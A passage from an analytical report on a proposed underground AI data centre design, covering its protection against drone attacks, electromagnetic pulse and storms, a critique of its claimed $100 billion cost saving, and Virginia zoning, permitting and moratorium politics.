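| Dry coolers | The operator has to reduce the computing load | Separate groups, spare units, steel mesh overhead |
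| Main cooling pipes and pumps | Part or all of the campus overheats within minutes | Buried pipes and duplicate routes |
| Generators and switchgear | Power fails, with no grid to take over | Separate buildings and large batteries |
| Fuel line | Generators stop when stored fuel runs out | A second line or more fuel on site |
| Air shafts | Blast or smoke enters the halls | Blast valves and several shafts |
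| Fibre-optic cables | Customers lose contact | Separate underground routes |
| Entrances | Crews cannot get in or out | Several exits and blast doors |

The coolers are the hardest part to protect because they need open air. If all of them stopped, the cooling water would become too warm within minutes, and the servers would have to slow down or switch off. If only a tenth of them stopped, the operator could use spare units or cut the load by about a tenth. A good layout would therefore divide the coolers, pumps and pipes into groups that can work independently.

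The power supply is similarly hard to protect. Generating power on site would protect the campus from an attack on a distant substation, but one attack could then hit both the power plant and the nearby data halls. If the power came from elsewhere by private line, an attacker could cut the line without touching the campus. Batteries that last 15 minutes would allow an orderly shutdown but would not keep the computers running during repairs.

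A successful attack on the surface could thus shut down a Renaissance campus while leaving its halls intact. This would still be much better than what happened to AWS, because the computers, which are the most expensive part of a data centre, would probably survive along with their data. The owner would have to replace coolers, transformers or generators, which could take months, but would not have to rebuild the whole data centre.

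The threat in Virginia also differs from that in the Gulf, because a criminal or saboteur is more likely to have a small drone carrying a few kilograms than a long-range military one. Such a drone could damage a fan or transformer but would do little to the inside of an ordinary concrete data centre. Burial would therefore protect the part that is already safest, and a steel mesh over the coolers might be a better use of the money. Jammers and guns are less practical, because American law generally prohibits private owners from jamming or shooting down drones.

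### How an electromagnetic pulse does damage

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth releases gamma rays, which knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, which makes them emit a powerful radio pulse that can cover much of a continent.

*Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019), by the US government's infrastructure security agency, CISA, divides the pulse into three phases. The first, E1, lasts from about a billionth to a millionth of a second. Its standard peak for design is 50,000 volts per metre. E1 produces sudden high voltages in cables, which carry them into electronics. The second, E2, lasts up to a second and resembles lightning, so many lightning precautions also work against it.

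The slow phase, E3, can last several minutes. The nuclear fireball and the heated upper atmosphere disturb the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through long conductors. These currents can overheat a power grid's large transformers. CISA recommends planning for 85 volts per kilometre in the continental United States. A cable running 348 m across a square Renaissance site would pick up about 30 volts, while a 100 km transmission line would pick up 8,500 volts.

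Having no grid connection is an advantage in both an electromagnetic pulse and a severe solar storm, which produce similar slow currents. According to an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report quoted by CISA, such a storm could cut more than 70% of the country's electrical service. A campus with its own generators could keep running as long as its fuel supply did. A private line from a power station ten miles away would bring back a little of the risk, with about 1,400 volts induced along its length.

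Microwave weapons, like nuclear weapons, can produce a damaging pulse. CISA describes some small enough to fit in a truck, a backpack or a suitcase. Their range is short, but their higher frequencies can pass through small gaps in a building and the cases of most equipment. They would also be much easier for an attacker to obtain than a nuclear missile.

### How little dry soil weakens the pulse

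An electromagnetic wave loses strength as it drives currents through the ground. The skin depth is the distance over which its field falls to about 37% of its original strength:

δ = √(2 / ωμσ)

Here f is the frequency in hertz, ω is 2πf, μ is the soil's magnetic permeability and σ is its electrical conductivity in siemens per metre. For ordinary, non-magnetic soil, the formula simplifies to about 503/√(fσ) metres.

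CISA uses a conductivity of 0.001 siemens per metre for poorly conducting ground in some of its models. At 1 MHz, near the lower end of the E1 range, this gives a skin depth of 16 m. Two metres of soil would weaken the field by 12%, or 1.1 decibels (dB). Damper soil with ten times the conductivity would weaken it by a third, or 3.5 dB. At much higher frequencies, dry soil behaves more like an insulator, and the simple skin-depth formula overstates how much it weakens the field.

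Some of the wave also reflects off the surface, which might reduce the electric field below ground by another 4 to 8 dB. According to CISA, a windowless concrete building provides about 10 dB of shielding. Together, the soil and concrete might provide 15 to 20 dB. CISA considers 10 to 20 dB enough to make damage from voltages in a building's internal wiring unlikely. But the soil and concrete give no protection against a surge that enters along a cable, and almost none against E3, whose skin depth in the same dry soil is tens of kilometres.

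### Shielding a building

WBDG, an online guide to building design, lists shielding, filters and surge protection as the main defences against EMP. The shield is a closed metal box around the equipment. An incoming pulse drives currents through the metal, and these create fields that largely cancel the pulse inside. CISA recommends steel sheets 3 to 6 mm thick, with continuous welds for the strongest protection.

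A steel shield around an entire three-level campus would need about the same area as the campus's waterproof membrane, 67 acres. At 3 mm thick, it would weigh about 6,400 tonnes, and welders would have to seal every joint. The owner could shield individual rooms or racks instead, but would still have to protect the pumps, power equipment and controls that keep them working.

Each wire that passes through the shield can act as an antenna, collecting the pulse outside and releasing it inside. A surge arrester diverts the highest voltages to ground, and a filter removes the remaining fast currents while letting ordinary power through. The Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (MIL-STD-188-125-1, 1998) requires that when engineers test this equipment by injecting a short pulse of 2,500 amps into an incoming power line,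 no more than 10 amps remain on the inside. Optical fibre avoids the problem if its cable contains no metal.

Generators outside the shield would require many filters. Bringing in 1,150 MW at 34,500 volts, a common distribution voltage, would mean carrying about 19,000 amps, perhaps over 30 circuits with three conductors each. The military standard sets a design goal of no more than two power feeders from a commercial grid. Putting the generators inside would avoid most of these cables, but generators that burn fuel would need large openings for air and exhaust.

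Builders protect water pipes and air ducts with a waveguide below cutoff, because these openings cannot take a filter. The waveguide is a metal tube too narrow for the pulse to travel along, and it must be at least five times as long as it is wide. For an air-filled tube, CISA estimates the cutoff frequency in hertz as 1.5 × 10⁸ divided by the width in metres. A tube 10 cm wide therefore blocks frequencies below 1.5 GHz, which covers the E1 pulse. Protection against portable microwave weapons requires openings of about 1 cm.

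Renaissance's main cooling pipes might be 3.4 m across, which gives a cutoff frequency of only 44 MHz, so much of the E1 pulse could pass through them. The builder could fill a section of each pipe with a honeycomb of narrow metal channels, but these would slow the flow and collect dirt. Because radio waves are about nine times shorter in water than in air, the channels would have to be about 1 cm wide to block the same frequencies.

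The military standard also sets targets of fewer than 20 pipe openings and fewer than 10 ventilation openings. A large campus could come closer to these targets if each 100 MW module had its own shield. Every emergency stair through the shield would need two shielded doors under the military standard, or one at CISA's third level.

Coolers have to stay outside. The Department of Defense allows evaporative heat exchangers outside the shield, because they cannot work inside a closed one, but requires special protection for them. Dry coolers would need similar protection, because a pulse that destroyed their fan motors or controls could cause an otherwise undamaged data hall to overheat.

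### The "level 3" claim

Salivio doesn't say which scale "level 3" refers to, but the most likely one is CISA's, which grades protection by how long an outage the owner can tolerate. Level 1 allows long outages, level 2 hours, level 3 minutes and level 4 seconds.

Level 3 calls for at least 30 dB of shielding. Level 4 follows military standards, including MIL-STD-188-125-1, and calls for at least 80 dB. The military standard generally requires that shielding up to 1 GHz, but CISA recommends extending both levels to 10 GHz to protect against microwave weapons.

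A shield's rating in decibels is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which it reduces field strength, so a shield that reduces the field three times as much rates 9.5 dB higher, and one that reduces it ten times as much rates 20 dB higher.

| Protection | Shielding | Reduction in field | What remains of 50,000 V/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete building without windows | 10 dB | 3 times | 16,000 V/m |
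| CISA level 3 | 30 dB | 32 times | 1,600 V/m |
| CISA level 4 and military standard | 80 dB | 10,000 times | 5 V/m |
| Three times better than military | 89.5 dB | 30,000 times | 1.7 V/m |
| Ten times better than military | 100 dB | 100,000 times | 0.5 V/m |

The two halves of the claim are hard to reconcile on CISA's scale. Level 3 shielding lets through a field more than 300 times stronger than the military standard allows. A building that outperformed that standard by a factor of three to ten would exceed the level 3 minimum by 60 to 70 dB, and the company would have good reason to advertise level 4.

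The claim could still make sense if the shield exceeded the military figure but the rest of the building met only level 3. Level 4 also requires double-door entrances, military testing and military-standard backup power, which a developer might decide to omit. Alternatively, the factor could describe the strength of the pulse that the design is meant to survive, which would be 150,000 to 500,000 V/m, or three to ten times the usual 50,000 V/m. CISA mentions Chinese and Russian claims of weapons that reach 100,000 to 200,000 V/m, so an engineer might have reason to plan for more than the standard. The company might also be using its own scale, perhaps connected with the rating system it plans for communities and regulators.

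Level 3 protection would already be a substantial achievement for a commercial data centre. CISA estimates that, in the worst case, a pulse could put about 20,000 volts on cables inside an unshielded building. A 30 dB shield would reduce this to about 630 volts, which is close to the 500 to 1,000 volts that ordinary equipment has to withstand in routine tests. CISA estimates that level 3 protection would add far less than 1% to the cost of the system at many sites, compared with 1% to 5% for level 4 if the designers include it from the start.

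The level 3 requirement for 30 days of protected power or fuel might be harder to meet. At full load, the campus would use 828 gigawatt-hours of electricity in that time. Generating it from diesel at 40% efficiency would take about 200 million litres, enough to cover the 30 acres to a depth of 1.7 m. A reactor holds many months of fuel, so it could avoid the need for this reserve. Gas turbines would need an equally large store or a protected pipeline. The owner could reduce the requirement by counting only part of the computing as essential.

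Drawings alone are not enough to certify any of this protection. The military standard requires tests of the shield after construction, of the cable filters and of the finished facility. Workers must also retest the affected area whenever someone cuts through the shield and repairs it. Since an owner would replace the computers several times over 30 years, the equipment doors would have to survive heavy use and still close tightly. Level 3 permits simpler tests, but each licensee would still have to measure its own building.

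### Storms and supply chains

Burial would protect the halls from wind, hail and flying debris. But ordinary data centres already have strong walls, and storms are more likely to stop them by cutting power. Renaissance would not rely on the public grid's overhead lines, but its coolers and any solar panels would remain exposed, and a hard freeze could still interrupt a gas supply. Flooding would be a greater danger underground than at the surface.

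The claim about supply chains is harder to understand, because an underground campus needs the same imported chips as any other, along with generators, transformers and cooling equipment that can take years to arrive. Repeated modules would make it easier to share spare parts, and a long-lasting fuel supply would reduce deliveries, but both would also help a data centre above ground.

### Spreading the risk over several sites

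Cloud companies usually protect their customers by keeping copies of their data elsewhere. AWS divides each region into at least three zones, physically separate but within 100 km of one another. If one data centre fails, others take over its work. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that losing one site should therefore matter relatively little, but losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity.

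The March strikes exceeded what this arrangement could handle. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that they knocked out two of the three UAE zones at once, so recovery plans that relied on another zone in the same region failed. The zones are far enough apart to keep a fire or a local power failure from affecting more than one of them, but attacks in a war can hit several.

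Copies in more distant regions worked much better and did not require underground buildings. AWS advised customers to restore their systems from remote backups, ideally in Europe, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. By September, most had resumed operations in other regions, according to the AWS statement in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. Many used backups or data they could still reach.

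For most cloud customers, keeping copies of their data in distant places is better protection than putting a data centre underground. An American customer, for example, can keep one copy in Virginia and another in Oregon. Distant copies cost much less than an underground campus and also help after a fire, a flood or a generator failure. The main exception is data that must stay within a small country, which may be one reason for the UAE's interest in underground sites.

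Large AI training campuses are harder to protect this way, although their data is easy enough to copy. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, a record of a model's state partway through training. A checkpoint for a model with two trillion parameters, at 16 bytes each, would take up about 32 terabytes. A link carrying 400 gigabits per second could send it to another site in 11 minutes, so an attack might destroy only a few hours of work.

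Computing capacity is much more expensive to duplicate. If an attack stopped a 1,000 MW campus, its owner would need another 1,000 MW to continue at the same speed. Keeping a second campus idle would roughly double the cost, and taking over one in use would interrupt the work already running there.

The owner could instead build ten sites of 100 MW and train one model across all of them. An attacker would then have to hit all ten to stop the whole project. But a signal takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre, far longer than it takes to cross a data hall, and the links between sites carry less data than those within a site. Training methods that exchange results less often can reduce the delays, though they may use the chips less efficiently. Serving finished models is much easier to divide, because each site can answer requests with its own copy.

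## The claimed saving of $100 billion over 30 years

The Renaissance System claims a saving in total cost of ownership of more than $100 billion over 30 years in the Virginia market, and a larger saving further west. Salivio does not report how many campuses the figure covers or what the company compared them with.

For a single 1,000 MW campus at full use, the saving of $3.3 billion a year would be about $0.38 per kWh of IT load.

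*$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026) describes a project at Paducah with about 1.2 GW of computing, powered by natural gas and batteries. Its developers put the total cost at $100 billion, so Renaissance would have to save as much over 30 years as they plan to spend on a slightly larger campus.

### What large users pay for electricity

Large customers in Virginia pay far less than 38 cents per kWh. *The Load Factor Effect* (Ahern, Alberg and colleagues, 2026) studied the rates of Dominion, the state's largest utility. It assigns 17.7% of $7.6 billion in annual costs to the class that contains most data centres. That class used 21.9 TWh, so it paid about 6.1 cents per kWh in 2022–23.

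Prices have risen since then. In the first three months of 2026, industrial customers paid an average of 10.28 cents per kilowatt-hour and commercial customers paid 11.52 cents, according to hiinformation's *Virginia Electricity Rates*, which republishes federal data. Data centres have driven most of the recent growth in the state's commercial sales, according to EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026). But the commercial class also includes shops and offices, which use power less steadily and cost more to serve, so a gigawatt campus would probably pay less than the commercial average.

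A price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour is a reasonable middle figure, close to the 8.34 cents in Epoch AI's cost model for a 1 GW AI data centre. At 8 cents, the 10.07 TWh used each year would cost the reference campus $806 million, or about $24 billion over 30 years. Free electricity would account for less than a quarter of the claimed saving. Even at the average commercial price, the 30-year bill would be $35 billion.

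Electricity is cheaper further west, so the projection of higher savings there seems odd. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2025 Average U.S. Electricity Prices* gives average prices across all customers of 11.41 cents per kilowatt-hour in Virginia, 10.18 in Texas and 9.56 in New Mexico. If prices for large users differed by the same amounts, avoiding the grid for 30 years would save $3.7 billion less in Texas than in Virginia, and $5.6 billion less in New Mexico. Stronger sunlight would make on-site solar power cheaper in the west, which might be the reason for the company's projection.

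### The cost of a conventional campus

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a typical AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The computers account for $30 billion of this, and the land, building, cooling and electrical equipment for the other $14 billion.

The $14 billion is near the middle of a wide range of construction costs. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* reports that the property firm Cushman & Wakefield estimates construction at $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt in the United States and Canada, excluding AI chips. Land makes up 7% of that cost, the building shell and site work 17%, and power infrastructure 21%.

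The table uses these figures to estimate the cost of a conventional 1,000 MW campus in Virginia at full use, in constant prices and without interest. The estimate assumes that the owner replaces the computers every five years.

| Item | Cost over 30 years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Land | $1.0 billion | 7% of $14 billion |
| Building, cooling and electrical plant | $13.0 billion | The other 93% |
| Computers | $180.0 billion | Six sets at $30 billion |
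| Electricity | $24.2 billion | 10.07 TWh a year at 8 cents per kWh |
| State tax on electricity use | $3.3 billion | 1.1 cents per kWh |
| Property tax | $8.7 billion | Assumed 1% a year of the campus's cost, with computers at half price |
| Maintenance | $11.7 billion | Assumed 3% a year of building and plant cost |
| Staff | $1.4 billion | Assumed 300 people at $150,000 a year |
| Water | $0.2 billion | 4.1 million cubic metres a year at an assumed $2 each |
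| Total | $243.5 billion | |
| Total without computers | $63.5 billion | |

The staff estimate is generous. Rowan Digital Infrastructure (2025), a developer with an incentive to advertise jobs, promises just over 40 permanent jobs at a 300 MW campus in Texas, equivalent to about 130 at 1,000 MW. The state tax took effect in July 2026, according to Enverus' *Demand Isn’t the Alibi You Think It Is*. It applies to electricity use, so a campus that generates its own power might have to pay it too. The table includes no sales tax on computers because Virginia exempts qualifying data centres.

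Epoch AI's cost model gives a similar total of $255 billion over 30 years, based on an annual cost of $8.5 million per megawatt for a 1 GW data centre. The close match is partly luck, because this model includes the cost of capital and assumes that the computers use 71% of their full power on average.

The computers cost the same above or below ground. Everything else costs $63.5 billion above ground, so even if Renaissance could excavate, build, power and maintain its campus for nothing, it would save a little under two-thirds of the $100 billion the company claims.

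Even with construction costs at the top of Cushman & Wakefield's range, electricity at Virginia's average commercial price, and maintenance and property tax raised to match, the total without computers is about $94 billion, which is less than the claimed saving. A single campus could therefore save $100 billion only if the design also reduced spending on computers, or if the baseline were much more expensive than these sources describe.

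### What Renaissance might cost

No construction price has been published, so any estimate has to combine figures for ordinary buildings with assumptions. JLL's *2026 average data center construction costs in the largest global markets* (2025) adds 20% for multistorey data centres in the Americas, which would be $2.6 billion on the $13 billion building and plant. JLL is a property firm that works for data centre owners and investors, and its figure is for buildings above ground. An underground structure also has to hold back soil and water, so the extra cost could be higher.

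Excavating 2.4 million cubic metres would cost $70 million to $240 million, assuming $30 to $100 per cubic metre including removal. Hard rock or contaminated soil would raise the cost, but even five times the upper estimate would be less than one-twentieth of the cost of a single set of computers.

The power plant is a larger expense. Ahern and colleagues assume $929 to $1,135 per kilowatt for an efficient gas plant, or $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion for 1,500 MW of capacity. Their figures come from a 2018 federal dataset. Turbines have become much more expensive since then, so assuming $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt seems more realistic. CloudHQ, a data centre company, sponsored the study, and low plant costs help its argument that data centres cover their own costs.

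| Extra item | Cost at the start | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Multistorey structure | $2.6 billion | JLL's premium |
| Excavation | $0.1–0.2 billion | Assumed unit price |
| Gas generators, 1,500 MW | $3.0–4.5 billion | Assumed price per kilowatt |
| EMP shielding | Near zero to $2.2 billion | CISA's estimates for levels 3 and 4, applied to $44 billion |
| Licence fee | $0.1–0.7 billion | Assumed 1% to 5% of building and plant cost |
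| Total | $5.8–10.2 billion | |

CISA has no commercial interest, but its percentages are general guidance rather than price quotations for a gigawatt campus. The licence fee is a guess, and a company that believed it could save an owner $100 billion would have reason to charge far more.

The owner might also save $0.9 billion on land by using 30 acres instead of 270. Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Center Development Cost Guide* (2026) reports that land values are diverging sharply between sites with power and those without. A campus that needs no grid connection could choose a cheaper site without power, but it cannot save more on land than the $1 billion in the table.

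Renaissance would not need separate backup generators either. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on research by the investment firm Bernstein, attributes about 6% of a data centre's capital cost to generators and turbines. Its other figures imply a total of about $33 billion per gigawatt, so leaving out generators and turbines would save about $2 billion per gigawatt.

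Power would bring the largest saving. If gas cost $4 per million British thermal units, an efficient plant would spend about $275 million a year on fuel. Maintenance at half a cent per kWh would add $50 million a year. Over 30 years, the campus would spend $9.7 billion on fuel and maintenance instead of $24.2 billion on grid electricity.

Renaissance would save about $17.6 billion on land, backup generators, electricity and water combined. Extra construction costs would reduce its advantage over the conventional campus to between $7 billion and $12 billion, roughly a tenth of the claimed saving. Even that depends on burning gas, which the company's statements appear to rule out. Solar power would avoid the fuel bill but cost more at the start. At the $1,754 per kilowatt that Ahern and colleagues assume, 4,600 MW of panels would cost about $8 billion, excluding batteries and land.

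Most of this saving comes from the gas plant, not from building underground. Enverus, which sells energy data, projects that dedicated gas plants will power roughly 40% of new American data centre capacity through 2030, partly because developers want to avoid queues for grid connections. Compared with a data centre that has its own gas plant, Renaissance would save little or nothing on power and would still have the added cost of its underground structure.

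### How discounting changes the result

Money saved in 30 years is worth less than money saved today, because an owner could invest today's money in the meantime or use it to repay debt. Analysts allow for this by discounting:

PV = S / (1 + r)^t

Here S is the saving, t is the number of years until it arrives, r is the annual discount rate and PV is the present value. The company implies a saving of $3.3 billion a year. At 8%, a reasonable rate for a risky construction project, one year's saving is worth $1.5 billion today if it arrives in year 10, $0.7 billion if it arrives in year 20 and $0.3 billion if it arrives in year 30.

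At a discount rate of 8%, a saving of $3.3 billion in each of the 30 years has a present value of $37.5 billion, and about 60% of that comes from the first ten years. If the whole $100 billion were saved at the end of year 30, it would be worth less than $10 billion today.

Salivio does not report whether the company discounted its estimate. If $100 billion is a present value, the saving would be even harder to achieve. The conventional campus in the table has a present-value cost of about $117 billion, including $85 billion for computers, so Renaissance would have to eliminate 85% of all costs. If the $100 billion is instead an undiscounted total spread evenly over the 30 years, its present value is $37.5 billion, which still exceeds the conventional campus's $32.6 billion in costs other than computers.

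Discounting is especially unfavourable to this design because the owner pays for the structure, shielding and generators at the start but avoids electricity bills over three decades. At a discount rate of 8%, the gas-powered campus that seemed to save $7 billion to $12 billion would produce anything from a saving of $2.6 billion to a loss of $1.8 billion.

An independent estimate supports the electricity part of this calculation. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 100 MW data centre would pay $836 million in present value over its lifetime under the Dominion tariff that starts in January 2027. That scales to $9.6 billion for 1,150 MW, compared with a present value of $9.1 billion for the reference campus's electricity bill at 8 cents per kWh, discounted at 8%. CloudHQ funded this study too, but it would gain little from slightly overstating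 what data centres pay.

### Ways to reach $100 billion

The most believable way to reach $100 billion is to count several campuses. If each saved $10 billion before discounting, the company would need ten, with 10,000 MW of computing in total. That is more than Virginia's existing data centre capacity, which Enverus puts at 6,000 MW. Enverus also projects 17,000 MW of new capacity across the regional grid through 2030, much of it in Virginia. If the company applied its savings to that whole amount, each 1,000 MW would have to save only $5.9 billion. But these would be the possible savings of an entire industry, and no single licensee could expect to receive them.

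One campus could save $100 billion by replacing its computers less often. In Epoch AI's cost model, a data centre costs about $13 billion a year if its computers last three years and $7 billion if they last seven, a difference of $180 billion over 30 years. However, the company would have to show why computers last longer underground. A conventional data centre can keep its chips at the same temperature, and owners usually replace chips because newer ones do more work for the same power, not because the old ones have worn out.

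Protection against attack could also save money by preventing the destruction of computers. A full set costs $30 billion, so a conventional campus would have to lose all of its computers more than three times in 30 years to account for the claimed $100 billion. An owner in Virginia would find that hard to believe, and could insure against some of the risk.

A longer-lasting building would save much less. Renaissance might avoid spending $13 billion if a conventional campus had to replace its entire building and plant once, but most of that would go on pumps, transformers, switchgear and other equipment that would wear out just as quickly underground. The shell and site work, which burial might protect, cost about $2.4 billion.

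Rising electricity prices might make the claimed saving more plausible. The average price in Virginia rose by 26.3% in the year to February 2026, according to Facilities Dive (2026). The American Action Forum, a policy group, reports that the price of reserving power plant capacity on the regional grid for 2025–2026 rose by 833% from the year before, partly because of data centres. It also projects that Virginia's energy demand will grow by 183% by 2040.

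For the reference campus's 30-year electricity bill to reach $100 billion, the price would have to rise by 8.5% every year, from 8 cents to about 85 cents per kWh. Prices cannot plausibly rise that fast for decades. Even if they did, Renaissance would save the full amount only if its own power were free. EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) reports that national industrial prices rose by 7.3% in the year to August 2026 and commercial prices by 4.3%. At 5% a year, the 30-year bill would be about $54 billion.

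A general rise in construction prices would not favour Renaissance much. Iacobacci reports in *US Data Centre Boom Raises Costs Across Construction Markets* that building costs in the main data centre markets are rising about twice as fast as the national average. A Renaissance contractor would hire from the same pool of electricians and engineers, and would also need excavation crews.

The company might also count avoided delay, since a campus without a grid connection could open sooner. To cover Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion in annual costs, an owner would need at least that much revenue each year, so opening a year early could be very valuable. But TCO does not normally include lost revenue, and at that rate Renaissance would have to open nearly 12 years before its competitor to reach $100 billion. It would also still have to wait for equipment. CRE Daily reports delivery times of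 60 to 100 weeks for generators and 38 to 63 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear, and an isolated campus needs more generators than a conventional one.

If electricity prices grew by 5% a year and Renaissance needed one fewer set of computers and avoided one rebuild, the saving would be just under $97 billion. This still assumes that Renaissance's own power and extra construction cost nothing.

### Whether 30 years is a sensible period

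A 30-year period suits the excavation, concrete and waterproofing, which should last for several decades. A shorter period would make an underground building look worse by charging its whole cost to a few years of use. Over the first ten years, the conventional campus would cost about $30 billion, excluding computers, and Renaissance would have much less time to recover its extra construction costs.

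The cost of the computers is hard to predict over 30 years, and they account for 74% of the total in the table. The owner would buy the last set about 25 years after opening, and nobody knows what those machines will cost, how much power they will draw or whether they will fit in the building. Replacing the computers every three years instead of every five would raise their cost from $180 billion to $300 billion, an increase larger than the entire claimed saving.

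A 30-year forecast also assumes that the building remains useful throughout. JLL's *Building data centers beyond the first term lease* (2026) warns that design choices made today will determine whether data centres can adapt to future hardware, cooling and energy needs. A buried structure is hard to alter, so a fair comparison should include the risk that part of the campus becomes obsolete before year 30.

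The company could make its estimate much easier to judge by excluding the cost of computers from both designs, unless it can show that Renaissance needs fewer of them or makes them last longer. It could then compare the buildings and power plants over 30 years, list annual costs separately and give the result at several discount rates. A prospective licensee would need at least that much detail to borrow for the project, since lenders would want to know how much of the saving would come before the loan is due.

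## Permits, local opposition and the first agreements in Virginia

The Renaissance System aims to sign licensees in Virginia in the first quarter of 2027. Each would still need approvals from its county, several state agencies and possibly the federal nuclear regulator. Building underground would help with zoning and stormwater but make the building and fire review harder. It would make no difference to the air permit or the approvals for the power plant.

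### Zoning and the site plan

A developer can build by right where a county's zoning already allows data centres. Staff check the plans, but elected officials do not vote. Elsewhere the developer needs a rezoning or a special exception, both of which require public hearings and a vote. Pascus (2026) calls Loudoun County the world's leading data centre hub in *Inside Loudoun County, Va.'s Fight Over Data Center Development*. The county ended by-right approval in March 2025, so new proposals there now need a special exception.

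Zoning controls both how owners use their land and what they build on it, so an underground data centre would still need permission. A power plant usually counts as a separate use and needs its own approval. But burying the data centre would remove most objections to its height and blank walls, and could leave more of the site available to build on. If a county required a 100-foot (30 m) buffer on every side of a square 30-acre site, only about 20 acres would remain for a conventional building. A buried one might extend beneath the buffer if the county applied the rule only to structures above ground.

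Two state laws signed in 2026 add to what a developer must submit. According to Virginia Conservation Network's *Bill of the Day* (2026), data centre developers must assess the noise that would reach nearby homes and schools. Localities may also ask for a study of the effects on water, farmland, parks, historic sites and forests. The delegate behind one of the laws filed it after constituents asked for minimum standards on location and sound, the Royal Examiner reports. An earlier version of the other law, the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 94* (2026), covers any "high energy use facility", which would presumably include a gigawatt campus at any depth. The second law also requires developers to disclose any new transmission lines and substations a project needs. A Renaissance developer might have none to disclose, which would be an advantage at a hearing.

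After the vote, county staff review a site plan showing roads, drainage, grading and planting. A buried building would simplify the planting but add shoring, blasting and truck routes for soil removal to the review. If the shoring anchors ran under a public road, the developer would also need the road authority's consent.

### Stormwater and groundwater

The company says it could avoid the stormwater ponds that hold contaminants, according to Salivio. Roofs and paving shed rain quickly, so Virginia's stormwater rules also require developers to slow the runoff and remove sediment and nutrients from it, whether or not fuel is kept on the site. Developers commonly use ponds to do this.

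A soil roof could do much of what stormwater ponds do. If two metres of soil could hold a fifth of its volume in water, the roof could absorb 400 mm of rain, far more than a severe storm brings. It would need good drains and time to dry out between storms. If roads, coolers and other hard surfaces covered ten acres, a 150 mm storm would still produce about 6,000 cubic metres of runoff from them. Underground tanks could store this water for cooling on hot days. The finished campus could plausibly do without ponds.

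Virginia generally requires a sediment basin on construction sites where three or more acres of disturbed ground drain to one place. The pit could collect much of the rain, but the contractor would have to clean the water before pumping it out. Large withdrawals in the eastern groundwater area need a state permit. Temporary dewatering for construction is generally exempt for up to two years, but permanent drains beneath the building might not be.

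### Air permits and the power plant

Most data centres need an air permit only because of their backup generators. Virginia DEQ's *Issued Air Permits for Data Centers* (2024) lists roughly 180 permits as of November 2024. Only two are Title V permits, the federal operating permits for major sources of pollution. Nearly all the others are for minor sources, because the generators rarely run.

Even with an efficient plant and good catalysts, a gas-powered Renaissance campus would emit more than twice the 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which a source generally needs a Title V permit. It would also need a more demanding review before construction, and in northern Virginia the owner might have to pay for emission cuts elsewhere. Fuel cells would make the air permit much easier to get, and a campus that burned nothing might not need one.

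The State Corporation Commission (SCC), which regulates Virginia's utilities, usually has to approve a power plant of this size. Solar and wind farms of up to 150 MW can use a simpler procedure at the Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ), but 4,600 MW of solar panels would take at least 31 such farms. Reactors would need federal licences. A private line from an off-site plant also raises a legal question. Virginia's utilities have exclusive service territories, so a separate company that sold power to the campus might count as an unauthorised utility. The data centre's owner might therefore need to own the plant and the line.

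Legislators considered requiring state approval for the data centre itself. LegiScan's *VA SB619* (2026) describes a bill that would have required an SCC certificate to operate any new facility with a demand above 90 MW. A single 100 MW Renaissance module would have needed one. The bill died in a House committee in March 2026, so the main decision still belongs to the county.

### Building and fire review

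The county's building official and fire marshal would review the structure, exits, smoke control and battery rooms. The rules for deep floors would apply in full. The reviewers would have few similar buildings for comparison, so they might hire outside specialists at the developer's expense. The modular plan could make later reviews easier, because a county that had approved one module would know what to look for in the next. Another county could start from the first one's review but would still have to decide for itself.

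### The politics in late 2026

Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026) describes several bills for the session that starts in January. Senator Russet Perry of Loudoun County filed the most prominent one, Senate Bill 843, with Senator Danica Roem of Prince William County. It would stop localities, DEQ and the SCC from approving data centres between July 2027 and July 2030. It would also block on-site power and other projects that serve only data centres.

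Renaissance would have no obvious way to avoid the bill's freeze on approvals. *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia* (Scott, 2026) reports that the bill covers site plans as well as rezonings and special-use permits, so choosing land with by-right zoning would not help. An agreement signed in the first quarter of 2027 would leave three to six months before the freeze, too little time to get a campus approved.

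Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026) reports that the pause would give Virginia time to plan for effects on the grid, transmission lines and customers' bills. Perry's stated reasons apply less well to a campus without a grid connection, so the Renaissance System's developer could reasonably ask for an exemption. To get one, the developer would probably have to name the power source, since legislators worried about pollution would want to know whether they were exempting a large gas plant.

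The bill's chances are uncertain. *Rally in Richmond to stop Virginia data centers* (Nwoko, 2026) reports that hundreds of people rallied on 24 October for a moratorium. But Governor Abigail Spanberger distanced herself from bans in July, according to *Spanberger distances herself from data center ban proposals* (Rowe, 2026). If she vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override her.

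In September Spanberger proposed her own package (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, *Spanberger takes aim at data center secrecy*, 2026). It would tighten environmental rules, make the industry pay more of the costs it causes and ban nondisclosure agreements between localities and developers. The ban could be awkward for a company that sells intellectual property and has published little about it, because a licensee could no longer use such an agreement to show a county the key details in confidence.

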